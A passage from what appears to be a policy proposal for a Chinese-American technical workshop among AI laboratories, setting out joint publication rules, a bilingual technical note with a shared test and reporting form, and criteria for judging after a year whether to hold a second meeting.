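- Neither host publishes anything about the discussion until both have approved the text.

The two universities publish a short technical note in Chinese and English. It contains the glossary, the harmless test, a form for reporting results and a list of points participants disagreed on. Both sides can publish it because it reveals no secrets and takes no position on either government's policy. Bilingual researchers check the two versions against each other.

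Before the workshop, the organisers should write down what would count as success a year later. Otherwise, they could treat every disappointing year as part of uneven progress and never have a reason to stop. They should not expect a new law within a year, but a second meeting is worthwhile if the four laboratories have run the test and at least one has changed its methods as a result. It would be an even better sign if a laboratory that did not attend had used the form, or if TC260 or its American counterpart, NIST, had asked about it.

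The organisers should not hold another meeting if nobody has run the test or if the hosts want to replace the engineers with people who only give speeches. They should also stop if participants keep asking for unpublished methods or if anyone has suffered for attending, however good the technical results were.

Even four completed tests wouldn't prove that the workshop caused them, since the laboratories might have run them anyway. If more laboratories apply than there are places, the organisers could choose at random among equally suitable ones and send the published note to the rest. Comparing the two groups a year later would show whether the workshop had achieved more than the note alone, though only roughly, because there would be so few laboratories.
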